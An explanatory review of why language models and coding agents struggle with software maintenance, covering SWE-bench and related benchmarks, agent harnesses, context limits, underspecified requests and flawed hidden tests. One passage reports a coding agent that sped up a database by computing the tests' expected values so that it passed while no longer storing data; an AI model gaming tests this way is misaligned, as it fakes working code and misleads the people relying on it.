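# Why language models fail to fit new code into an existing program during software maintenance

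## What a maintenance change requires and how a language model attempts it

Software maintenance means changing an existing program by fixing faults, adding features, moving it to newer versions of the software it relies on, or reorganising code that has become hard to work with. Over a typical program's life, maintenance costs far more than writing the first version. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, write short self-contained pieces of code well. When they change an existing program, they often write code that is reasonable by itself but wrong for that program.

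A language model's change may fail to fit the existing program for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The person asking may have left something out of the request, the model may have lacked a fact about the rest of the program, or it may have had that fact and still written the wrong code. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what a change has to get right.

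### Programs and the changes people make to them

A repository contains all of a software project's files and their recorded history. Most of the files hold code; the rest hold tests, settings and documentation. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected programming tasks from twelve popular Python projects. The average task's repository had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests.

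Programmers divide code into functions and classes. A function is a named piece of code that does one job, such as adding up the prices in an order. A class groups data with the functions that work on it. For example, a customer class might hold an address and a function for changing it. Functions and classes use one another by name. If a checkout page calls a function named `order_total`, the page depends on that function, and anyone who renames the function or changes what it returns can break the page without editing the page's code.

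For *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), experienced developers took 1,136 real changes and traced by hand which other functions, classes and variables a programmer would need to see to make each one. That came to about four files, twenty functions or classes and 460 lines per change. By comparison, the human solutions in SWE-bench edit 1.7 files and 33 lines on average. A programmer clearly has to read far more code than they write, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and *CONTEXTBENCH* selected hard ones.

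Maintenance changes come in four main kinds. A bug fix makes the program do what its programmers intended. A feature adds new behaviour. Refactoring rewrites working code so that people can read or extend it more easily, without changing what the program does. A migration moves code to another language, library or version, also without changing what it does. A bug fix may take one line, while *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a migration from Scala 2.13 to Scala 3 that took a year. The paper also sorts programming tasks by scope, from a single function through a self-contained unit such as a file or class to a whole project. A one-line bug fix can still be a project-level task if the right line depends on code elsewhere.

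### What it means for a change to fit

The surrounding program is the existing code, tests, settings and conventions that a change must be consistent with. A change fits when it meets four requirements.

- It builds against the project as it really is. Every name the new code uses exists, and every value has the type (number, text, date) that the new code expects.
- It does what the request asked for, including whatever a colleague would have understood the request to include.
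- It leaves other behaviour intact. Programmers call existing behaviour that a change breaks a regression.
- It follows the project's structure and conventions: where such code belongs, which existing functions it should reuse, how it names things.

Take an invented online shop. The checkout page uses `order_total`, and so does the page where customers reprint old invoices. The shop keeps all its discounts in one file, which the sales staff edit. The owner asks for 10 percent off for members at checkout, and a model adds the `if` line and the line under it:

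```
def order_total(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    if order.customer.is_member:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The shop's customer records have an `is_member` entry, so the code builds, and members get their 10 percent discount at checkout. But the invoice page runs the same function, so an invoice that a member paid in full last March now reprints at a lower amount. The sales staff will also look for the new discount in the discounts file and not find it. The change meets two requirements and misses two, and nobody could tell from reading only those five lines. If the shop had named the entry `has_membership` instead, checkout would have stopped with an error the first time anyone used it. That would have been worse for the customer, but the programmer would have noticed it much more easily.

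Models make similar mistakes in real projects. One SWE-bench task was to change how Sphinx, a documentation generator, formats a certain heading when a certain setting is on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such work, edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, so a test with the setting off failed. Gu and colleagues describe a request for the astronomy library astropy to support a new file format. Astropy's developers take "support" to mean both reading and writing the format, but the models wrote only the code for reading it. In eleven generated patches that Jimenez and colleagues examined closely, the models tended to write plain code from scratch where the project already had code to reuse, and they showed little regard for the project's style.

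### The chatbot and the coding agent

In 2023 the usual way to get help from a model was to paste a file into a chatbot, describe the change, and copy the revised file back. A chatbot used this way has only what the person pasted, and it cannot run the program to check the revision. The next section discusses a 2023 study of ChatGPT on maintenance tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues automated a version of this process. A keyword search picked files from the repository, and a script gave the model the request and as many of those files as would fit. The model had one attempt to answer with a patch, which is a set of edits that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Models had trouble with the format, and only 43 percent of the patches from Claude 2, the best model they tested at the time, could be applied to the files. With the correct files supplied, Claude 2 solved 4.8 percent of tasks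 by writing patches and only 2.2 percent by rewriting whole files.

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to search, read, edit and run code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and controls what text the model receives. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) demonstrates the mechanism with a deliberately small agent called Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark's harness sends the model the request and a list of five tools: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The model selects one, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model selects "finish" and returns a patch.

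Commercial agents have more tools but work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user typing "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

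An agent can therefore look up what a chatbot would have to guess, but it may not. During development, Valente noticed the model patching files it had never opened and added an instruction to read every file before changing it. Ark, running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, then solved eight of ten short maintenance tasks on a toy shop program. In one failure, the agent was asked to rename a function. It changed the definition and the test it could see, but another file still imported the old name, which broke the program there. In the other, it was asked to reject incomplete orders, but a customer record without an identifier still produced the wrong kind of error. Both patches passed all the tests available to the agent. Ark attempted only ten tasks, once each, so its score is nearly meaningless as a measure of coding agents in general. The failures are more informative because in both,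 the agent had the tools to find the problem but stopped before finding it.

### How a fact about the program reaches the model

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must resend everything the model should take into account with each call. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bolin notes that this limit covers the model's output as well as its input.

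The input for the Sphinx task was 1,558 lines long, or 20,882 tokens. At that rate, the average SWE-bench repository would need nearly six million tokens, and Claude 2's context window held 100,000, less than 2 percent of that. Context windows have grown since, but people also use models on a wider range of programs. Gu and colleagues point to repositories at Google with over a billion lines, so someone or something still has to choose which code to put in the window.

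The other source is parametric memory, which is what a model knows from training rather than from reading during the task. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) treats these two sources as the only ways a needed fact can reach an edit. These facts include names, imports, configuration values, what the tests expect, the rules of a migration, and conditions that must always hold. Some of them connect files in ways the code doesn't show, because a rule in a document can govern two files that never mention each other.

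In the invented shop, parametric memory covers how Python adds up a list and what a membership discount usually looks like. It covers the invoice page only if the shop's code was in the training data, which is unlikely for a company's private code but quite likely for a famous open-source project. This complicates any experiment that uses a famous project, because a model may make a correct edit without having read the file that justifies it.

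A model can also lose access to a fact it has already read. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost. It advises putting lasting rules in a convention file, a document in the repository that tells coding agents how to write code for the project. Claude Code looks for a convention file named CLAUDE.md, and can instead read AGENTS.md, which other agents use.

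In principle, this can separate two of the three explanations. If a needed fact was in neither the context window nor parametric memory, the model lacked knowledge and could only guess. If the fact was in the window and the code contradicts it, missing knowledge cannot be the reason. In practice, the distinction is less clear because parametric memory is hard to inspect.

### How researchers grade a change

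Most of the evidence on maintenance changes comes from tasks in the format that Jimenez and colleagues introduced with SWE-bench. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub, a site where projects keep their repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They ran those tests with and without the programmer's solution and discarded every task where no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests called a function that the solution had created, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

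For each task the model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests that will grade it. Those come in two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and must pass after it, which checks that the patch did what was asked. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and must still pass after it, which checks that the patch broke nothing. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that do. Jimenez and colleagues also named the other possible outcomes:

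| | Every pass-to-pass test passes | At least one pass-to-pass test fails |
|---|---|---|
| All fail-to-pass tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some fail-to-pass tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No fail-to-pass test passes | No-op | Regression |

(They keep the word "regression" for the worst case. In ordinary use it covers the whole right-hand column.)

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a patch that repairs seven of ten target tests. The task still counts as unresolved, just as it would if the patch had repaired none. A resolve rate alone therefore does not show whether failed patches were near misses or repaired nothing. In 2023, most unsuccessful patches that could be applied made no fail-to-pass test pass.

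Claude 2 resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks in 2023. Current figures come mostly from SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a set of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer descriptions and more reliable tests. On that set, archived results from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, put Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90 percent or higher in every band of difficulty. Better models, the move from single attempts to agents, and cleaner tasks all contributed to the rise, but the two figures do not show how much each contributed. Most of the tasks are also short, with 455 of the 500 rated at under an hour's work. Newer benchmarks cover harder material. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists SWE-bench Pro for longer tasks and FEA-Bench for new features, along with versions for other programming languages.

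Tests of this kind cover the four requirements unevenly. Code that does not build usually fails them at once. They check the requested behaviour and the preservation of old behaviour only where somebody wrote a test for it, so the shop's discount would count as resolved if no test reprinted an old invoice. They hardly check whether the discount belongs in the discounts file. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that passing tests is not enough, because generated code is often less thorough or less readable than what people write.

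A maintenance change takes several steps and can go wrong at any of them. The discussion below starts by comparing isolated code with changes inside a program, then takes the steps in order: working out what the request leaves unsaid, finding the relevant code, having the needed facts available while writing, making the correct edit and carrying it through everywhere, following the project's structure and conventions, and checking the result before somebody builds the next change on it. It then uses the evidence from all the steps to assess how much each of the three causes explains.

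## Isolated functions and classes compared with changes inside a program

### ChatGPT on 48 maintenance tasks

*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 130 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the site's accepted or most popular one in 97 cases. When they used the same questions to test whether ChatGPT could change existing programs, it failed more often than it succeeded.

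The 48 maintenance tasks came from Java projects on GitHub. Kabir and colleagues searched for edits in which a developer changed an existing file and added a link to one of the Stack Overflow threads, because the thread probably described what the developer was trying to do. For each edit, they gave ChatGPT the file from before the edit and a request, such as adding a method (a function that belongs to a class) that joins two arrays (lists of fixed length). ChatGPT had to return the whole revised file and saw no other file from the project.

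A revision counted as a success if its logic matched what the developers had written. By that standard ChatGPT succeeded on 22 of the 48 tasks. In the 13 projects that the researchers could build, meaning turn into a program that runs, it succeeded on 5. In the other 35, where they could only read the code, it succeeded on 17. The 26 failures break down as follows:

| What went wrong | 13 tasks in projects that build | 35 tasks in other projects |
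|---|---|---|
| Project-specific logic missing or different | 3 | 10 |
| Unchanged code left out of the returned file | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer unusual cases handled | 2 | 3 |
| Not the optimised solution requested | 1 | 1 |

(One revision had two of these faults, so the table adds up to 27.)

Half of the failures involved problems with project-specific logic, which is behaviour that a particular project needs but a general solution would not include. Seven revisions left out much of the original file. This mistake occurs mostly when using a chatbot, since a coding agent can edit the file directly. In one of the tasks about unusual cases, ChatGPT had to check whether a character is printable, and its code missed several kinds of unprintable character that the developers' code caught, such as Tab.

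Most of these mistakes would not have stopped the program from building. Of the eight failures in the buildable projects, only two caused build errors. In one, most of the file's old code was missing. In the other, ChatGPT had to check whether a circle and a rectangle overlap, and used a variable named `radius` without declaring it.

The five successes in the buildable projects were a method for joining two arrays (in two different projects), a pair of methods for converting data to and from a text format, a method for counting the lines in a file, and a method for reading a file as text. Almost any program could use these as they are. Kabir and colleagues noted that the logic in all five was unrelated to the surrounding code.

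One of the failures shows how reasonable code can fail to fit an existing program. ChatGPT was asked for a method that checks whether a port is free on a given machine. A port is a numbered entry point through which a program receives network connections, and two programs normally cannot use the same one at once. The developers and ChatGPT each wrote a method that takes a computer's name, `hostname`, and a port number. Both methods try to open the port and report it as free if it opens or as taken if the attempt causes an error.

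The developers' method opens the port at the address that belongs to `hostname`. ChatGPT's method never uses `hostname`, so it gives the same result whichever name the program passes in. ChatGPT also turned on a reuse option, which affects whether a program may take a port that an earlier connection has not fully released. The developers had turned this option off and left a comment explaining that the code would otherwise go wrong on Macs.

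Kabir and colleagues suggested three possible causes for these failures: requests that were too narrow or ambiguous, a limited understanding of the surrounding program, and a limited ability to write code. They tested none of these, which would have required repeating the tasks with fuller requests or more of each project's code. The port example fits more than one of the causes. The request did not mention Macs, so it lacked information needed to set the reuse option. But `hostname` is in the first line of the method ChatGPT returned, so missing information cannot explain why the rest of the method does not use it.

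The figure of 22 out of 48 is rough. It may understate ChatGPT's ability because the code had to match the developers' logic, a test that can reject a valid alternative. In four of the failures, for example, ChatGPT's code could throw an exception (stop and report an error) where the developers' code would not. Whether that is a fault depends on the code that calls the method, and the study did not run the code to check. The figure may also overstate ChatGPT's ability, because the tasks came from popular questions and public code that predate the end of its training data, so it may have seen some of the answers.

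### Functions that depend on their project

A better comparison would take isolated and dependent code from the same projects and grade both the same way. HumanEval, the best-known early benchmark, could not do this because all its functions are standalone, meaning they use only what comes with the programming language. OpenAI released it in 2021 with 164 short problems that people wrote for the benchmark. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the solutions average about eight lines.

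Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, analysed the 100 most popular Java projects and the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that more than 70 percent of the functions were not standalone. The `order_total` function in the invented shop is a typical case, because nobody can write it without knowing how the shop stores an order. They then built a benchmark of 230 Python and 230 Java functions from real projects. For each one they removed the function, asked a model to write it again, put the result back into the project and ran the tests. The model behind ChatGPT at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo, solved these shares of the functions on its first attempt:

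| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone functions | 35.9% | 64.9% |
| Functions that depend on other code | 15.5% | 19.7% |

Two much smaller models had lower scores but showed the same pattern. More attempts did not help much. gpt-3.5-turbo still failed on more than three quarters of the dependent Python functions when it had ten tries at each.

Yu and colleagues gave the model only the function's name, first line and description, without any of the surrounding code, and they attribute its poor results to that missing code. Their comparison therefore mostly measures how a model performs when it has to guess the names and types that a project uses. It may understate the problem, because they left out functions that needed ten or more outside names. *DevEval* (2024), a later benchmark, reports that the dependent functions in CoderEval need fewer than two outside items on average.

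In Python, some of the difference between standalone and dependent functions must come from something other than ignorance of the project. Among the standalone Python functions, the model solved 52 percent of those that needed no imports, but only 15 percent of those that used the standard library, the collection of code that comes with the language. That is no better than its score on dependent functions, even though the standard library is the same in every project and a model should know it well from training. The Java results do not show this, since the model did best there on functions that used the standard library.

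More recently, *PolyCodeEval* (2026) compared plain requests with three methods that first retrieve code from the repository, and also found that models wrote better functions with the extra code. The size of the improvement depended on the model and on how each method processed the retrieved code, so adding more code to the context window does not guarantee a better function.

### Invented classes and real ones

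Classes are more complex than single functions because their methods must work together. ClassEval, the first benchmark for classes, appeared in 2023. According to *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024), it has 100 classes with 412 methods, covering topics such as bank accounts and chat systems. People wrote these classes by hand for the benchmark, and they are almost entirely self-contained. Even so, *OpenClassGen* (2025) reports in its review of earlier benchmarks that models did significantly worse on them than on single functions.

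*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) compared these invented classes with 400 classes from real Python projects. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each class, the models received a skeleton with the first line and description of every method, and had to write the code inside. Their code passed 84 to 89 percent of the tests on the invented classes and 25 to 34 percent on the real ones.

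The models also made different kinds of errors on the invented and real classes. On the invented classes, 72 percent of errors came from code that ran but produced a wrong result. On the real classes, almost half were attribute errors, compared with only 2 percent on the invented ones. An attribute error occurs when code tries to use something that an object does not have, such as `has_membership` in the shop, where the entry is called `is_member`. The models made no syntax errors, so they could clearly write valid Python.

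Rahman and colleagues conclude that models have a basic weakness in writing classes that even perfect information about the repository could not overcome. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they showed the models only the skeleton. They acknowledge elsewhere that they could not fully separate the difficulty of writing a class from the effect of missing project information. However, the gap was nearly as large for classes that barely used other classes as for those that relied heavily on them, which is the paper's best evidence that missing information is not the whole explanation.

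They also mention a contrary result. On RepoClassBench, another benchmark of real classes, models initially had similar scores of 24 to 34 percent. Tools that let the models look things up in the repository and revise their work raised the scores by 40 to 54 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues regard the tools as a way around the models' weakness. But if a model writes the class correctly once it can look up the names it needs, a lack of information was probably a large part of the problem. The tools also gave the models more chances to correct themselves, so this result is not conclusive.

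Giving the models full documentation for every method raised their scores by at most about 3 percentage points over giving them none. Showing them two similar classes from other projects raised the scores of five of the seven models by 4 to 7 points, but only when the documentation was incomplete. The examples also introduced a few new errors, because models copied imports and data entries that did not exist in the class they were writing.

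*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how a lack of surrounding code affects results. The study compared several ways of writing the same 300 self-contained classes. In one, the model wrote each method without seeing the code of the others, and a program then combined the methods. The share of correct classes fell to as low as 1.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for the best result with any approach.

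### People writing a small program with ChatGPT

In all these experiments the model worked without a person to correct it. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (Hyun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 people who each had 70 minutes to solve programming tasks with ChatGPT's help. Participants could write code themselves only after ChatGPT had failed three times on the same problem. They used either free models such as GPT-3.5 or paid ones such as GPT-4o.

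Twelve participants worked on five separate functions from websites of practice problems. Ten of them passed all 72 tests, and the other two passed at least 90 percent. The remaining 24 participants worked on programs made of several classes that depend on one another. The best of them passed 121 of the 228 tests, or 53 percent, and the worst passed 16.

The 53 percent makes the gap look larger than it was. The 228 tests covered two programs, an online shop with 128 tests and a home gym with 100. Participants could start on the gym only after passing 121 of the shop's tests, and most never got that far. The best participant's 53 percent was therefore 95 percent of the shop's tests, passed in the same 70 minutes that others had for five short functions. On the shop's tests alone, participants who gave ChatGPT worked examples averaged about 85 percent, and everyone else about 59 percent. A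 gap remains on this measure, but a good part of the original gap comes from the time limit.

The participants were also writing new classes from a design document, so this was not maintenance in the usual sense, though it became more like maintenance once they started fixing the code they had. Hyun and colleagues examined 675 errors and found 82 in which a repair had damaged code the participant was not trying to change, for example by removing an attribute or swapping the order of a function's inputs. Another 82 came from classes that should have used one another but did not. For example, ChatGPT would write a plain list called "products" and ignore the product class it had written earlier in the same conversation. In 16 of these cases, the participant had left the other class out of the request. The information was available in the other 66, so they are early examples of wrong edits in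 the right place, which a later section covers.

### How far the gap had narrowed by 2026

In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo solved 73 percent of HumanEval with ten attempts at each problem, while Claude 2 resolved about 2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench. By April 2026, leading models solved over 90 percent of HumanEval and coding agents resolved over 75 percent of SWE-bench Verified, according to Chen and colleagues. In newer results from Vals AI, the best models also resolved 90 percent or more of SWE-bench Verified.

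The gap between writing short functions and making short repairs to well-known Python projects has nearly closed. Scores on these two benchmarks are now too close to the maximum to show whether any gap remains. Better models and the move to agents both helped narrow it. Agents helped with the repairs, while HumanEval still involves writing one function from a description.

Large pieces of new code remain difficult for models to write. The 45.6 percent in *ClassEval-Pro* was the best score among five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, on classes that need nothing outside Python's standard library. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) tested 13 newer models on writing whole repositories from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.39 for repositories with about 6 modules (files or groups of files that do one job) and 0.04 for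 those with about 119. The best model, GPT-5.6-terra, scored 0.32 overall and 0 on 41 percent of the tasks.

None of this new code had to fit an existing program, so these scores are not evidence about maintenance. They do show that isolated code is easy for models only when it is short. Changes inside a program may have looked so hard in 2023 only because they were bigger tasks.

### Task length, memorised answers and stricter grading

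Length affects how well models write classes. They do much worse on the classes in *ClassEval-Pro*, which average about 118 lines, than on those in the original ClassEval, which average 46. But when Rahman and colleagues included the length and complexity of the code in a statistical model, these accounted for only a small part of the gap between invented and real classes. The models also did about equally well on an older group of real classes, averaging 74 lines, and a newer group averaging 188. Scores from the two studies are not quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues count only classes that pass every test, while Rahman and colleagues count the share of tests passed.

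Nor does it explain the early failures in maintenance, since the human solutions in SWE-bench are short and ChatGPT's port method was shorter still.

Memorised answers are a more serious concern. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so later models have probably seen its solutions during training. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* that ChatGPT did well on common problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, but much worse on new ones of medium or high difficulty. Some of its apparent skill with isolated functions therefore probably came from remembering solutions it had seen in training.

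Rahman and colleagues tested for this by comparing scores on real classes from before and after the models' training. Six of the seven models showed no significant difference, and the seventh showed a negligible one. This suggests that familiarity with a real project's code did not help the models much, though nobody outside the companies that trained them can confirm what they had seen. The test did not cover the invented classes, which have been public since 2023. If the models had memorised some of those, their score of 84 to 89 percent is too high and the true gap between invented and real classes is smaller.

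The comparison in CoderEval is less exposed to this problem because its standalone and dependent functions come from the same projects, so a model is about as likely to have seen either kind. Later experiments with the same benchmark have a different kind of leak. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) points out that RepoScope, an earlier tool for finding relevant code, left each function's tests in the repository, where the tool could find them. A model that can read the tests has a good idea of the right answer, so RepoScope's scores may be too high.

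Grading can also create a gap, because SWE-bench gives no credit for a partly successful patch. *PolyCodeEval* found a persistent difference between the share of tests that models passed and the share of functions that passed all their tests. But Rahman and colleagues gave partial credit for both invented and real classes, so an all-or-nothing rule cannot explain the gap between them. Their tests for the real classes were in one respect more lenient, since they exercised only 59 percent of the paths through the code, compared with 93 percent for the invented classes, but adjusting for this barely changed the gap.

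Their tests have a different weakness. A program generated them from the original code, and many check details such as the exact type of a value. A model could therefore fail for making a different but sensible choice, much as ChatGPT could in the study by Kabir and colleagues.

Lenient tests also inflated the early scores on isolated functions. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 study that added many more tests to HumanEval, which lowered models' scores by 19 to 29 percent. Part of the gap in those years therefore came from isolated functions that only seemed to work. CoderEval also avoids most of this problem. It adds tests where a project's own tests left parts of a function unchecked, and it requires both standalone and dependent functions to pass every test. The dependent functions still scored far lower in an experiment where the model could not see the code they depended on.

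## Working out what the request leaves unsaid

The first step in a maintenance change is to work out what the person wants. Requests are often short because the writer expects the reader to know the project. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a request as underspecified if it lacks information an expert would need to write a successful solution. A short request can therefore be sufficient if an expert could fill in the rest from the code.

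### Three kinds of omission

Suppose the owner of the invented shop writes, "Let customers cancel an order from their account page, and tell the warehouse when they do." The request leaves out three things.

- The wanted behaviour. The owner has not said what should happen if half of the order has already shipped. The shop has never allowed cancellations, so nothing in the repository answers this, and the model has to ask.
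- An exact name. The warehouse program acts on a message titled `order_void` and ignores titles it does not recognise. If the new code sends `order_cancelled`, the customer gets a refund and the parcel too. The warehouse program is in the same repository, so a model can find the right title by searching.
- A project constraint. Everyone at the shop knows that orders must stay in the database, because the accountant needs them. Nobody has written this rule down, but the code for refunds marks an order as refunded and keeps it. A model that reads that code can infer the rule. One that does not may delete the cancelled order.

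A model can fill in an omission by reading only if the answer is somewhere it can read, whatever kind of omission it is. If another company ran the warehouse program, the model would have to ask for the title too. If the shop's help page already explained what happens to half-shipped orders, the model could read that instead of asking.

Agents often fail to use information in files they could open. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined 200 tests that agents had written from short requirements and that missed some deliberately planted faults. For 120 of them, the information the agent lacked was in files it could open. For most of the other 80, it was only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed. The proportions may differ when agents change a program instead of writing tests.

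Some wanted behaviour is so obvious that nobody writes it down. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests, but it no longer stored any data. The values in the tests followed a pattern, so the new code calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. Nobody had written in the requirements that the database must store what users give it. Lorica uses the case to illustrate the gap between what people want and what they write down. But no expert would have needed that requirement written down, so a fuller request is the wrong remedy here.

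### Details that only the tests reveal

Benchmark tasks can also be underspecified, because the hidden tests that grade them may rely on details that the description leaves out. One SWE-bench Verified task concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue asked for the diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about the type of a value. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many valid solutions fail because they lack a function with this name. Reading the repository would not help, since the function did not exist yet. OpenAI had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests like this but missed this one.

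A hidden test treats both kinds of name alike, even though people who use pylint would never notice what that function is called, while a message with the wrong title would certainly affect the shop's warehouse.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of these unstated names using SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded tasks called milestones, and 35 published runs by coding agents. An automatic check searched every test for the names, file paths and exact values that the test depends on. In 25 of the 98 milestones, at least one test needed a name or path that the description did not give and nobody could infer.

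In many languages, a compiler must translate a whole group of files, which Ding calls a build unit, before any of it can run, so one unknown name can stop every test in the unit. Units with an unstated name or path failed in 80.6 percent of runs, versus 48.4 percent for comparable units without one. The affected units might also have been harder in other ways, so Ding ran a more direct test on the reference solutions, which are correct by definition. Withholding one hidden name from the solution stopped the unit's tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

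Part of the measured failure therefore comes from the grading. An agent can write code that does everything the description asks and still fail all of a unit's tests because of one hidden name. But the grading does not explain all of the failure, because comparable units without a hidden name still failed almost half the time.

When Ding removed the affected tests, the ranking of the models held up, probably because every agent received the same descriptions and faced the same hidden names, so all lost marks in much the same places. The affected tests still shifted scores within individual repositories, and they favoured agents that happened to reproduce the original project's names. A leaderboard of this kind can therefore rank agents fairly well while understating how good they all are.

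The frequency of the problem seems to depend on how the benchmark was built. Across four more benchmarks, Ding found gaps in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

Mismatched names also cause failures in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages. Of 1,304 failed stages, 236 failed because the hidden tests would not compile. *FeatureArc* attributes 228 of those to the agent, and 61 percent of the 228 to interface mismatches such as missing names or wrong types. Interface mismatches therefore account for about 140 failed stages, or 11 percent of all failures.

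Tests can also require details other than names. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework. Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the task, as written in the issue, was to stop the crash. The hidden test passes only if the fix returns the exact text "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the selector already returned whatever the user had submitted, so a fix that followed this existing behavior would fail the test.

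To find more such cases, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best submissions resolved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. The flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap exceeded 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

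They then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61 percent of which now passed. Some of those patches were probably wrong, because looser tests also accept bad code. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. Accepting all the newly passing patches would raise each of the 30 submissions' scores by 33 to 60 tasks out of 500. Submissions with similar scores could therefore change places, so the ranking on Verified may be less secure than the one Ding checked.

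### The history of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear descriptions and for tests that might reject a valid solution. Three engineers judged each task independently. Only 500 tasks were kept, and they were the standard measure of coding agents for about a year and a half.

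OpenAI returned to the benchmark in February 2026, when progress on it had slowed. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the developers' solution, like the function name in pylint. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. For example, the tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy checked all three faults that the original change had fixed, although the description covered only one.

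The audit also showed that models had learned some of the answers in training. One Django task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 filled this gap from memory while working on the task, recalling that Django had introduced a setting with that name in around version 4.1.

OpenAI considers about 82 of the tasks flawed. A model that resolves 90 percent of the benchmark fails at most 50 tasks, so it must pass at least about 32 of the flawed ones. It may pass a few through lucky guesses or habits that models share with Django's developers, but memory plausibly explains many of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

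OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken too. In one task, the description's examples began a line with one space but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the request failed. To avoid faulting every vague description, the reviewers had agents study each repository and separate ambiguity that nearby code could resolve from information that was really missing.

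### Whether agents ask, and what they ask

When the answer is not in the repository, an agent can ask the person who made the request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this with all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten each issue, mostly by removing code samples and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full issue and knew which files needed editing.

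The models did not ask questions unless their instructions told them to. When they were required to ask, every model resolved more of the shortened issues, by up to 74 percent compared with not asking. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six at using the answers, reached 89 percent of its score on the full issues, while the weaker Llama 3.1 reached only 54 percent of its own. When the models could choose when to ask, most could not reliably tell a shortened issue from a complete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent.

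Nearly all the conversations covered the expected behaviour or the nature of the error. Agents asked less often which files to edit, something they could find out for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 got file locations from the user in 12 percent of issues, and the two weakest models did so in about 30 percent. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the repository for the locations even after the user had provided them.

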